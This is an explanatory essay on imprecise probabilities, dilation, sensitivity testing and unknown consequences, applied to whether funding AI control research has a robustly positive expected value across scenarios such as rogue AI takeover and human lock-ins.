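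Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also concludes that Elga does not prove his case. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if imprecise credences are a kind of vagueness. "Tall" is a vague word, since no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. If the bettor's credence is vague in a similar way, she can rule out refusing both bets without knowing which one to take, because refusing both would be irrational on every exact credence she might settle on.

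The dispute has reached people who make choices like the funder's. In July 2026 Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote in his post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo 2026), that he agrees with the paper and so is not concerned about DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. One commenter proposed that the bettor take Bet A at the start, since this guarantees that she won't refuse both bets. The commenter also asked whether treating the two situations differently was any worse than choosing exact numbers just because they came to mind.

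Grilo's conclusion is too quick, because it needs a stronger claim than Elga makes. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person has exact credences, but he allows that the same evidence may permit several different ones. If Jane's evidence permits both 0.45 and 0.55, she may regard the job as good or as bad, and Elga's argument doesn't help her choose. She would assign the job a definite expected value, but another rational person with the same evidence could assign one with the opposite sign.

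### Reporting how easily a credence would move

People who prefer single numbers can also show how little they know by estimating a credence's resilience, which is how well it would hold up against new evidence or further thought. Jane might say that her credence is 0.5 but that she expects a week of talking to former employees to move it by about 0.15. Her credence that a well-tested coin will land heads is also 0.5, but another week of tosses would hardly change it. Ranges are supposed to capture this difference, but an estimate of resilience does so while keeping the single number. It also helps Jane decide whether to investigate further.

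Keeping the exact number has practical advantages. If Jane's best guess is 0.46 and she rounds it to "about even", she loses an expected value of +0.8. In forecasting tournaments, rounding the best forecasters' probabilities to the nearest tenth makes their predictions less accurate, even on messy subjects such as wars and elections. This is good evidence that a careful person's exact guess can contain information she couldn't easily justify. The evidence is weaker for lock-in, because forecasters learn within months whether they were right about an election, but nobody has ever been able to check a forecast about a civilisation run by advanced AI.

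Single numbers are also easier to score. The usual method, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the distance between her probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she really believes 0.7, the penalty she expects for reporting q is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

Under the Brier score, an adviser who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.25 if she reports either 0.5 or 0.9, so she does best by telling the truth. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report always has a lower expected penalty than any other report. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. They argue that Joyce therefore can't hold both that credences are rational because of their closeness to the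 truth and that weak evidence calls for sets of probabilities. A person could keep ranges and give up the claim about accuracy, so the theorem doesn't show that ranges are irrational. But a funder who asks her advisers for ranges can't rely on a scoring rule to keep the advisers honest.

Defenders of ranges reply that a credence can be resilient either because someone has a great deal of evidence or because no more evidence is ever likely to arrive. Jane's credence in heads is resilient for the first reason. If she made up a credence that a human civilisation would be better than one run by rogue AI, it might be just as resilient, because she can't test it before one of them exists. To separate the cases, she could ask how far her credence would move if she consulted an ideally well-informed forecaster. She would expect almost no change for the coin, but for the civilisations she might expect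 the forecaster to say anything from 0.2 to 0.9, which is more or less a range.

Critics respond that a range only moves the arbitrary choice to its ends. If Jane can't defend 0.5 against 0.52, she can hardly defend an upper bound of 0.6 against 0.62. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of his own ranges are arbitrary, but he regards ranges as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind and thinks a single probability would be an even more arbitrary guess. His answer works well when the exact ends don't affect the conclusion. For example, Jane is as unable to rank her options with a range from 0.38 to 0.62 as with one from 0.4 to 0.6. His answer works less well if her upper bound is close to 0.5, because an arbitrary choice between 0.49 and 0.51 then determines whether the job has a robust sign. Elga mentions Scott Sturgeon's suggestion that the ends of a range should themselves be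 vague. Jane could then honestly say only that it is unclear whether the sign is robust, which would give her little help in choosing.

### When new evidence widens a range

Oddly, new evidence can also sometimes make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose that Jane's prospective employer delayed half of its past models, so her credence that it will delay the next one is exactly 0.5. She asks an executive, who says that it will. He may know the schedule, but he also wants to recruit her and knows what she would like to hear. She thinks the chance that he answers correctly, whatever the truth is, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9.

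If that chance is r, her credence in a delay after hearing his answer is

0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r.

She has to do this for every distribution in her representor, so her credence goes from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.3 to 0.9. If he had said that the company would not delay, her new credence would have been 1 − r, which runs from 0.1 to 0.7. Either answer replaces her single credence with a wide range, and she could have worked this out before she asked.

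Critics find this hard to accept. People normally expect evidence to leave them at least as well informed as before, but Jane knows in advance that she will lose her precise credence whatever the executive answers. She might even pay him to keep quiet. Someone who uses single numbers avoids the problem. If her credence that he would answer correctly is 0.6, hearing him say there will be a delay moves her credence in the delay from 0.5 to 0.6.

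A defender of ranges can reply that Jane's uncertainty existed before she asked. The distributions in her representor all gave the same chance of a delay, but they differed on how the executive's answer related to the truth. Her summary of 0.5 left out that difference, and his answer made it relevant. This explains where the extra width comes from, but the result is still inconvenient. A funder who consults experts with unclear motives may find that an intervention had a robust sign before the conversation but not afterwards. She can't restore it by ignoring the answer, but she can try to narrow r, for example by checking what the executive has told earlier recruits.

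### How much room to leave for backfire

Whether ranges make much difference to work on AI risk depends on how wide they should be. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, don't take a position on whether rational people may have imprecise credences. They argue that it hardly matters here, because no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for this work. To show why, they describe what someone would have to believe to think that it does very little good. She might expect only 10¹⁴ future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by 0.001% of its size. The number of lives saved would then be

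10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000.

That is 0.001 lives for every $100. At Mogensen's figure of $4,500 per life, $100 spent on bednets saves about twenty times as many. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, and they don't think any reasonable representor contains a distribution that leads to it. They admit that the claim about representors is less clear than the one about single credences, and that the whole issue is contentious.

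DiGiovanni quotes their claim and replies that it significantly understates how badly interventions could backfire. The calculation illustrates his concern, because all three of its numbers are positive, so making them smaller reduces the benefit but never turns it into a harm. If the spending raised the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion, 10,000 lives would be lost. Choosing less pessimistic numbers doesn't help, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the spending changes that chance by 0.1% of its size, the result is a billion lives saved or lost.

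Greaves and MacAskill mention that AI safety funding could backfire, but they think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. But someone who states her beliefs as a range can doubt that the funding does more good than harm without making that claim. She can do so as long as she can't rule out every probability distribution on which the harm is larger than the benefit. DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on controlling AI systems, and he gives reasons for his bounds, as Jane should for hers.

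| What DiGiovanni estimates | His range | Some of his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance that rogue AI systems lock in their values | −2 to +1 percentage points | The research may work and inspire others, but it may also speed up AI or make companies complacent |
| Change in the chance that benevolent humans lock in theirs | −0.5 to +1 percentage points | Benevolent humans are a plausible alternative if the research prevents or causes a takeover |
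| Value of a rogue AI lock-in | 0 to 1 | Rogue systems could leave humans nothing or a small share |
| Value of a benevolent human lock-in | 0.2 to 2 | Humans may be more or less thoughtful and cooperative than AI systems |

Under these ranges, the research could fail in implementation, because it could raise or lower the chance of a rogue lock-in, and in outcome, because the ranges for the values of the two lock-ins overlap. DiGiovanni thinks that possibilities nobody has thought of make the ranges even wider.

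He admits that he invented the numbers, so they can't show that a well-informed person's range would also include both signs. The disagreement is mostly about who has to give a reason. Greaves and MacAskill leave a distribution out of the representor if it seems unreasonable to them, while DiGiovanni keeps it in unless someone can say what rules it out. The funder doesn't have to settle this for all AI safety work at once. She can look at the distributions on which her research grant does harm and ask what she knows that counts against them. A record of companies delaying releases because of similar research would be a reason to drop some of the distributions on which the grant makes companies complacent, but a general feeling that safety research must be good on balance would not be a reason to drop any.

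## Testing whether the sign survives changes in the estimates

The funder now has a map of four attractor states and a range for each of her estimates. To learn whether her grant has a robust sign, she needs a formula that combines the estimates, so that she can change them and watch the total. The grant's effect is the sum, over the four states, of the change in each state's probability times that state's value:

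effect = Δp(Rogue) × v(Rogue) + Δp(Benevolent) × v(Benevolent) + Δp(Malevolent) × v(Malevolent) + Δp(Other) × v(Other).

Here Δp(Rogue) is how much the grant changes the probability of Rogue, and v(Rogue) is the expected value of the future if Rogue happens. The four changes in probability must sum to zero.

Because the changes in probability sum to zero, only the differences between the values matter. If the funder adds 5 to all four values, the total stays the same. She doesn't have to say how good a future run by rogue AI systems would be in absolute terms, only how it compares with the other three futures. If one percentage point of probability moves from Rogue to Benevolent and nothing else changes, the effect is 0.01 × (v(Benevolent) − v(Rogue)).

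Each value is an average over everything its label covers, so its range should span the reasonable estimates of that average, not the best and worst worlds anyone can imagine. As the funder's first calculation showed, a grant that might backfire can still have a clearly positive expected value. DiGiovanni makes a similar point in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a set of readers' questions with his answers. He uses "robust" to mean that a verdict doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to allow for considerations nobody has thought of, not that it has a narrow margin of error.

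### Three pairs of estimates

DiGiovanni applies the formula to research on keeping AI systems under control. Besides his ranges for Rogue and Benevolent, he needs three more:

- The change in the probability of Other runs from −2.1 to +2.6 percentage points, because the research might affect a race between AI developers that ends in war.
- The value of Malevolent runs from −0.5 to 0.1, because he finds some human motives frightening.
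- The value of Other runs from −0.2 to 1.5, partly because aliens might settle space if nobody from Earth does, and he can't tell whether they would do it better or worse.

He gives no range for the change in Malevolent, since the other three changes determine it.

He then picks three pairs of estimates from inside these ranges. Each cell below multiplies a state's change in probability by its value.

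| Estimates | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| 1b | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| 2a | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2b | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3a | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0020 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
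| 3b | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the research makes a takeover two points less likely in both rows. Only the value of a benevolent human lock-in changes, from 2.0 to 0.2, which turns a benefit into a harm twice as large. In the second pair, the research makes a takeover more likely instead of less. In the third, it prevents some takeovers, but most of the freed probability goes to Other instead of Benevolent. The pairs match the failures of outcome robustness and implementation robustness that the funder looked for on her map.

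DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses, so nobody should read +0.0058 or −0.0122 as a finding about safety research. The funder can still use these numbers to practise four tests that she can later run on better ones.

### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of one input at which the total is exactly zero, with everything else held fixed. To find it for Benevolent in the first pair, the funder leaves that value as an unknown, v:

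−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010v + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0
0.010v = 0.0142
v = 1.42.

The research does good if a benevolent lock-in is worth more than 1.42 and harm if it is worth less. She now only has to ask whether she has good reason to put the value above 1.42, which is about twice the 0.7 she has assumed for Rogue. The break-even value lies well inside DiGiovanni's range of 0.2 to 2.0, so someone who accepts that range can't call the sign robust.

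Break-even values work for probabilities too, as long as she says where the probability goes. In the second pair, any change in Rogue comes out of Other or goes into it, and the total simplifies to

−0.002 − 0.5 × Δp(Rogue).

This is zero when Δp(Rogue) is −0.004, so the research has to lower the chance of a takeover by more than 0.4 percentage points to have a positive effect. A smaller reduction is not enough because these estimates treat Other as fairly good (0.5), and the research takes probability away from Other and adds some to Malevolent.

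In the third pair, the research moves 0.2 points from Rogue to Benevolent and Other. The total is zero when Benevolent receives 0.075 points, or three eighths of the amount moved. The research therefore helps if a failed takeover leads to a peaceful and decent society, rather than a ruined world, more than three times in eight, and a funder would need to estimate how often that happens.

### One input at a time

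Next she moves each input from one end of its range to the other, returns it to where it was, and goes on to the next. Starting from estimate 1a, where the effect is +0.0058, the four values give these results:

| Value she changes | Range | Effect at the low end | Effect at the high end | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 0 to 1 | +0.0198 | −0.0002 | 0.99 |
| Benevolent | 0.2 to 2 | −0.0122 | +0.0058 | 1.42 |
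| Malevolent | −0.5 to 0.1 | +0.0055 | +0.0061 | −6 |
| Other | −0.2 to 1.5 | +0.0040 | +0.0193 | −0.64 |

The table shows that the sign depends heavily on the comparison between benevolent humans and rogue AI systems, so if she has a month to investigate, she should spend it on that. The value of Malevolent hardly matters here, because the research moves only a tenth of a point into that state, and tyranny would have to be far worse than DiGiovanni allows to change the sign.

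She can't change one probability alone, because the four changes must sum to zero. Suppose she thinks the research would take one more point from Rogue than in estimate 1a. The effect rises by 0.013 if the point goes to Benevolent, but falls by 0.007 if it goes to Other and by 0.009 if it goes to Malevolent. Learning that the research works better than she thought could therefore be good or bad news, and a table that listed one range for the research's success, without showing what replaces a takeover, would hide this.

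This test also depends on the starting point. From estimate 1a, no value of Other within its range changes the sign. From 1b, where Benevolent is worth only 0.2, the effect starts at −0.0122 and becomes positive once Other is worth more than 1.36. When researchers report that they varied every assumption and the conclusion held, they may have only varied the assumptions one by one from a favourable starting point.

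### Inputs together

To catch such combinations, she has to change several inputs at once. It is easiest to begin with the two that mattered most. With the probabilities of estimate 1a, and Malevolent and Other left at their values there, the effect is

0.010 × v(Benevolent) − 0.020 × v(Rogue) − 0.0002.

| | Benevolent worth 0.2 | Benevolent worth 1.0 | Benevolent worth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rogue worth 0** | +0.0018 | +0.0098 | +0.0198 |
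| **Rogue worth 0.35** | −0.0052 | +0.0028 | +0.0128 |
| **Rogue worth 0.7** | −0.0122 | −0.0042 | +0.0058 |
| **Rogue worth 1** | −0.0182 | −0.0102 | −0.0002 |

The effect is positive if Benevolent is worth more than about twice as much as Rogue, because the research lowers the probability of Rogue by two points but raises the probability of Benevolent by only one. Nearly all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing in this estimate. If every prevented takeover led to a benevolent lock-in, Benevolent would only have to be better than Rogue. Funders who disagree about how good these futures are may still agree on whether Benevolent is twice as good as Rogue.

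With more than two inputs, a table no longer fits on a page, so analysts usually have a computer draw thousands of random combinations from the ranges and calculate the share with a positive total. For the two inputs above, if every value in each range is equally likely, the share is 54% and the average effect is +0.0008. A grant writer could easily report from these figures that the research is more likely than not to be good.

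But the average depends on where the ranges end, as it did for Jane. If the funder had ended the range for Benevolent at 1.8 instead of 2, the share would be 49% and the average −0.0002. Someone who states her beliefs as single probabilities may average the estimates if the draws match her credences. DiGiovanni warns people who use ranges against both averaging the estimates and picking the story that feels most plausible. The funder can still use random draws to find combinations that change the sign, and then look at what they have in common.

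### A search for the extremes

A funder with a representor can test the sign by finding the highest and lowest expected values across all the distributions in it. The sign is robust if it is the same for both. The formula makes these extremes easy to find, because they always lie at the ends of ranges or where a constraint stops her from going further. To find the highest, she assigns a high value to every state that gains probability and a low value to every state that loses it. She does the opposite to find the lowest.

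If she keeps the probabilities of estimate 1a and varies all four values, the effect ranges from −0.0203 to +0.0336. If she varies the probabilities too, it ranges from −0.0845 to +0.092, which is more than three times as wide. But it is hard to see how technical research could produce either end of that wider range. To reach +0.092, the research would have to make a takeover, a benevolent lock-in and Other all more likely, and cut the chance of a malevolent human lock-in by 4.6 points. Reaching −0.0845 would take the reverse of all four changes. DiGiovanni never proposes either, and in his six estimates the chance of a malevolent human lock-in rises by between 0 and 0.5 points.

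The odd combinations appear because the search treats the ranges as independent, so it can combine values that may each be reasonable alone but not together. The funder can remove these combinations by adding constraints. If she holds the change in Malevolent between 0 and +0.5 points, as in the six estimates, the effect runs from −0.0365 to +0.0365, less than half as wide as before. The sign is still not robust, but this range reflects the reason much more accurately. She should also check that no state's probability falls below zero. If she thinks a malevolent lock-in has only a 3% chance without the grant, the grant can't reduce it by 4.6 points.

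Constraints on the values can do more to settle the sign. Suppose a simpler grant moves one point from Rogue to Benevolent and does nothing else. If the two values can vary independently, the effect runs from −0.008 to +0.020. But some causes would raise or lower both values. For example, if a settled galaxy can support more happy lives than we think, humans and AI systems could both make use of that. If the funder can show that Benevolent is between 0.5 and 1 better than Rogue, however good Rogue is, the effect runs only from +0.005 to +0.010, so its sign is robust even though the range for each value is as wide as before.

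She needs an argument for that constraint, and a shared cause like physics isn't enough. The worst case assigns 0.2 to benevolent humans and 1 to rogue AI systems, and DiGiovanni suggests how this could happen. Humans may be unusually stubborn about philosophy and lock in mistakes where AI systems would have kept thinking, which would lower the value for humans without changing the value for AI systems. Anyone who excludes this combination has to explain why such stubbornness is unlikely or would matter less.

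One of the readers in Tremlett and DiGiovanni asked whether the set should contain every distribution the evidence doesn't rule out, or only those that someone has a positive reason to take seriously. DiGiovanni accepted neither standard as it stood. He would set credences much as a believer in single probabilities does, but include several distributions whenever choosing one of them seems arbitrary. When the funder sets constraints, she may therefore exclude a combination if she can give a reason against it, as with the 4.6 points, but not for convenience.

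### A small shift towards something much worse

Even good knowledge of the probabilities doesn't guarantee a robust sign. In a toy case that DiGiovanni gives later in the same series, an intervention moves 10 percentage points from Rogue to Benevolent and 1 point from Rogue to Malevolent. The funder knows both figures exactly. She also knows that Benevolent is better than Rogue and that Rogue is better than Malevolent, but she has only rough ideas of how much. The effect is

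0.10 × (v(Benevolent) − v(Rogue)) − 0.01 × (v(Rogue) − v(Malevolent)).

The grant's effect is negative if the loss in the second move is more than ten times the gain in the first. If Benevolent is worth 0.8, Rogue 0.7 and Malevolent −0.5, all within DiGiovanni's ranges, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 1.2. The effect is then 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002, even though the grant moves ten times as much probability to Benevolent as to Malevolent. If Benevolent is worth 1.0 instead, the effect is +0.018.

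The same sum shows how the funder could settle whether the grant is good. Within DiGiovanni's ranges, Rogue can be at most 1.5 better than Malevolent, so the second move can lower the total by at most 0.015. If she can defend the claim that Benevolent is more than 0.15 better than Rogue, the grant is good on every combination the ranges allow. That claim is still about futures nobody has seen, but it is much easier to defend than an exact value for each of them. A critic could seriously object that tyranny would be far worse than −0.5, but merely pointing out that the value of Benevolent is uncertain would not be a serious objection.

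### How long the difference lasts

So far each state has had a fixed value, with no mention of how long it lasts. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* builds a model in which the result depends mostly on duration. Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. The other pays for work to reduce existential risk, such as pandemic research, to make it more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists a thousand years from now. He asks how much value the second grant produces after that date.

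His formula is

expected value = p × ∫ (value per year at time t) × e^(−rt) dt.

The first factor, p, is how much the grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the thousand years. The integral adds up the value of having survived, with each year's value reduced by the chance that something has since erased the difference the grant made. That could be a later catastrophe that would have destroyed the civilisation anyway, or another civilisation arriving to fill an empty world. These events happen at a rate of r a year. If r is one in ten thousand, the grant's difference has about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

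Tarsney deliberately chooses a tiny p. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on it for the whole thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He models the value per year in two versions of the future. In one, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and the average star supports 300 million people. In the other, everyone stays in the solar system and the value per year never changes. The table shows how many units the grant is worth in each version. The grant beats public health wherever the figure is above 1.

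| Rate of events that end the difference | People settle the stars | People stay in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 years | 47 million | 0.01 |

The break-even rate is about 0.000135 a year if people settle the stars, and about 0.000000012 if they stay in the solar system. In some parts of the star-settlement version, a rate ten times lower makes the grant ten thousand times more valuable. Starting settlement 500 years later lowers the break-even rate only slightly, to 0.000133. The grant's value is proportional to p. In the solar-system version, if p were 10⁻¹⁰ and each year were worth a hundred times as much, the grant would be worth more than public health at any rate below 0.006.

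Tarsney then changes several inputs together. For some favourable assumptions, he uses the lowest credence he thinks a reasonable person could have. He avoids full distributions because the result would depend on their extreme ends, which nobody knows. He assigns a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that r is at most one in a million. These alone make the grant worth at least 47 units. If he adds a one in a hundred chance of much faster travel and a one in a million chance that settlers use nearly all of a star's energy to run happy digital minds, it is worth at least 160 billion. Almost all of this value comes from the case where people settle the stars, r is low and settlers run digital minds. On these minimum credences, that case has a probability of only 10⁻¹², and Tarsney is uneasy about letting such small probabilities determine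 the result. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of the faster travel or the digital minds might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that he can't prove it.

These tests all concern the size of the effect, and its sign comes from the assumptions. Tarsney sets harmful side effects aside at the start. He notes that p can be negative but assumes it is positive, because nobody would choose the grant without believing that. The value of each star could also be negative, and when he allows for uncertainty about it, he assumes that the average is not negative outside the most favourable case. As in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, if the grant lowered the chance of survival by the same amount, every benefit in the table would become an equal harm.

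Tarsney discusses one doubt about the sign. A civilisation might last for millions of years but move between good and bad periods, so that its survival is worth nothing on average. He replies that the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly, which is unlikely. This is a fair answer to someone who says that the value is zero, but it doesn't address the fear that the value is negative, because a negative average doesn't require such a balance.

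He also assumes that the grant affects only survival. He says that actions have several effects, but one is usually so much larger than the others that an analyst can ignore the rest. That may be reasonable for a grant that protects people from asteroids, but it is risky for AI safety, where the same research may affect both the chance of a takeover and the chance of a tyranny, and the two could last equally long.

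The funder can still use his treatment of time. If all four of her attractor states were equally likely to last, allowing for the chance of collapse would shrink the total without changing its sign. But some lock-ins may be more fragile than others. In estimate 1a, Benevolent is worth 2.0. Suppose that figure assumes it lasts, and that the future is worth 0 if it collapses early, like Other in the same estimate. If the chance that it lasts is q, its value is 2.0q, and the research is good only if q is above 0.71. The chance of lasting might well be lower than that for benevolent rulers who tolerate rivals and hold elections, but higher for a rogue AI system that tolerates nobody.

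### What no range can test

A sensitivity test varies only what is in the model, so it leaves some of the funder's most important assumptions untested. DiGiovanni assumes, for simplicity, that the research changes which state the world settles into but hardly changes how good each state is. Suppose that Benevolent has a 30% chance once the funder makes her grant, and that methods developed with her money lead benevolent humans to treat their AI systems slightly worse, so that its value falls from 2.0 to 1.98. This 1% drop lowers the expected value by 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is more than the whole benefit of +0.0058 in estimate 1a and so changes the sign. No test on the original formula would have found this, because the formula has no term for the grant's effect on the value of a state.

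The labels can also mislead her, because one label can cover futures of different value. Suppose half of all rogue takeovers would lead to futures worth 0.4 and half to futures worth 1.0, which gives the average of 0.7. The research might not prevent both kinds equally. If it prevents only the worse kind, the effect in estimate 1a is +0.0118, and if it prevents only the better kind, the effect is −0.0002. Cruder AI systems may be easier to stop and may also lead to worse futures, in which case the research does better than the average suggests. She would have to divide Rogue into two states to find out.

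She can do that, or add a term for changes within a state, and then run the four tests again. She can't do either for a possibility she hasn't thought of. If her grant's effect stays positive in every test, anyone who disputes the sign must either reject one of her ranges or constraints, or name something she left out.

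## Allowing for consequences nobody has thought of

The funder can rerun her tests whenever somebody names a new possibility, but the possibilities nobody has named could matter more than all the ones she has considered. A medieval person who cared about the far future might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever thinking of supporting science. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this example as an objection that longtermists have to answer. DiGiovanni thinks we are in much the same position today.

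### Three premises and a conclusion

His argument from unawareness has three premises:

1. To prefer one option to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised reasoner would give it the higher expected value. This reasoner has our evidence but can think through every possible consequence in full detail.
2. If our own understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no good reason to expect that reasoner to rank either option higher, or to rank them equal.
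3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two options is that coarse.

It follows that we have no impartial grounds for preferring any option to any other.

The first premise requires only that the funder's reasons favour one answer on balance, so she can meet it without knowing what a better-informed reasoner would conclude. Suppose a bet wins 3 units if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. A reasoner who could calculate the coin's flight would value the bet at either +3 or −1. The funder can't tell which, but she has equal reason to expect each, so she expects (3 − 1)/2 = +1 and takes the bet.

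DiGiovanni accepts that we have some reasons to favour safety research, but denies that we can say whether they outweigh the reasons against it. He argues that the possibilities we have missed, or have imagined only in outline, probably include important ones on both sides. He doesn't rely on the mere possibility of a bad surprise, which exists for every choice. Someone who uses single probabilities will reject the second premise, and other critics object to the idea that options can be incomparable. Facts about AI could overturn only the third premise.

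### The catch-all and the ideas that occur to us

The catch-all is the hypothesis that the truth is something not on our list. Let c be the funder's credence in it, and d the average difference her grant would make if it were true. On estimate 1a the grant was worth +0.0058. If that figure covers only the futures she has described, and the grant doesn't change c, the total is

(1 − c) × 0.0058 + c × d.

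| Credence in the catch-all | Value of d at which the total is zero | Size compared with the known effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0522 | Nine times as large |
| 50% | −0.0058 | The same |
| 90% | −0.0006 | About a ninth |

A small catch-all reverses the sign only if the grant does far more harm in the missing futures than good in the ones she knows, but a large one can reverse it with much less harm. She has little basis for estimating the size of the catch-all or the harm, because she can't inspect futures she hasn't imagined. Ignoring the catch-all wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a label such as "Benevolent" still covers many futures she has never distinguished.

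Biased sampling makes it hard for her to infer the missing considerations from the ones she has, because some kinds of idea are more likely to occur to us than others. Suppose 100 equally weighty considerations bear on the grant, 50 on each side. If she thinks of 30% of the favourable ones and 20% of the unfavourable ones, she will have 15 for and 10 against, and the grant will look good when the true balance is even. She could correct for this if she knew the two percentages, but she knows only that applicants describe benefits, that alarming stories are easy to remember, and that most of the people she consults have read the same books. She can't tell from those facts which way her list leans overall.

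### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill has defended the simplest reply, which is that the untraceable harms and benefits of an action cancel out in expectation, so we can base our decision on the effects we can estimate. This resembles Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness. Nate Soares takes a similar view of events that surprise everyone. If he has no reason to think they make an outcome more or less likely, he doesn't change his credence in that outcome.

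DiGiovanni answers that we can't keep assuming this balance after discovering a new consideration. Suppose the funder treats the unknown effects of a campaign for the moral status of AI systems as balanced, and then learns of a new way for the campaign to backfire. There may be more dangers like it, which is a reason to think worse of the effects that are still unknown. She may also have just found the main danger, which is a reason to think better of them. She has no grounds for saying that these two reasons are exactly equal, so she can't declare the remaining effects balanced again. One critic replied that if discoveries show which way our estimates err, we should correct the estimates and continue as before. DiGiovanni responds that discoveries suggest several corrections in different directions.

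The prospect of discovering a consequence that upsets the balance gives someone who uses single probabilities no reason to change her estimate now, because it should already equal the average of the estimates she expects to have after learning more. For someone who uses ranges of probabilities, perfect balance is only one of many possibilities she can't rule out. The reply that unknown consequences balance out also works better for Greaves's example of delayed pedestrians than for a newly discovered way for AI research to cause a coup, because there is usually no matching way for the research to prevent one.

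A more modest reply is that the known effects are a fair sample of all the effects, so an intervention that looks good on the known ones is probably good overall. The obvious objection is that the sample may be biased, even if we don't know in which direction. The funder can partly test the reply by finding a list of considerations that people discussed ten years ago and checking whether it leaned the same way as those that have come up since. If it did, she has some evidence that early ideas are a fair guide to later ones, at least among ideas that people are able to find.

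### Strategies that worked before

Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in the year 1800. This person could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might have guessed that it was important to promote world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone. Those look like good choices in hindsight, and Tomasik infers that they may still be among the best choices for us.

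DiGiovanni grants that this is some evidence but thinks it very weak. We can explain why peace and reflection helped people over the next two centuries, since human welfare then depended on economies, societies and human bodies. The long-run future may depend on how AI systems far more capable than people settle space, and the historical record has no examples of that. Whether those two centuries went well also depends on what we count as success, and someone who wanted in 1800 to save immortal souls would regard modern philosophy as a disaster. Even by our own standards the record is mixed, because dictators also reflected on utopian ideas, and stable, prosperous societies built factory farms.

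There is also a selection problem, because Tomasik knows how things turned out, while the person in 1800 would have had to choose among many causes that seemed just as wise. A fairer test would take the strategies thoughtful people recommended at the time and count how many we still approve of. Until somebody does that, the funder can treat past success as a good reason to expect peace to help people over the next few decades, but only a slight reason to expect it to improve a lock-in.

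### Simple arguments

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason to trust broad strategies. A detailed argument fails if any of its steps fails. The case for better information or economic progress has few steps, so it should hold up even if our picture of the future is badly wrong. If longer chains of effects are also less likely, or cancel each other out, the simple effects should make up most of the total effect.

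That last inference depends on how many long chains there are. Suppose each step in a chain has a 50% chance of holding, and all effects are the same size. Then the total weight of the effects a given number of steps away is the number of those effects multiplied by the probability of each one.

| Steps in the chain | If each effect leads to one more | If each effect leads to three more |
|---|---|---|
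| 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 |
| 3 | 1 × 0.125 = 0.125 | 27 × 0.125 ≈ 3.4 |

In the middle column, one-step effects have as much weight as all the later ones combined. In the last column, the later effects outweigh them almost at once, even though each long chain is less likely than each short one. The later effects might still cancel out, but that argument relies on the first reply again. DiGiovanni makes the same point without numbers, arguing that Christiano needs either a reason for the complex effects to average out or a low limit on their combined probability.

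A simple argument can go wrong by leaving out a larger effect. For example, faster technological progress has generally made people better off, which suggests that speeding it up is good. But if the main effect of faster progress is now to bring forward powerful AI and leave less time to make it safe, speeding it up is harmful. An argument's simplicity is a good reason to trust that the effect it describes exists, but it is little reason to assume that other effects are small.

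### Aiming at a lock-in that is close

If a lock-in could happen within ten years, the funder may not need to predict the far future. She only has to affect a fairly near event, and the lock-in will preserve the result. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest replies in theory.

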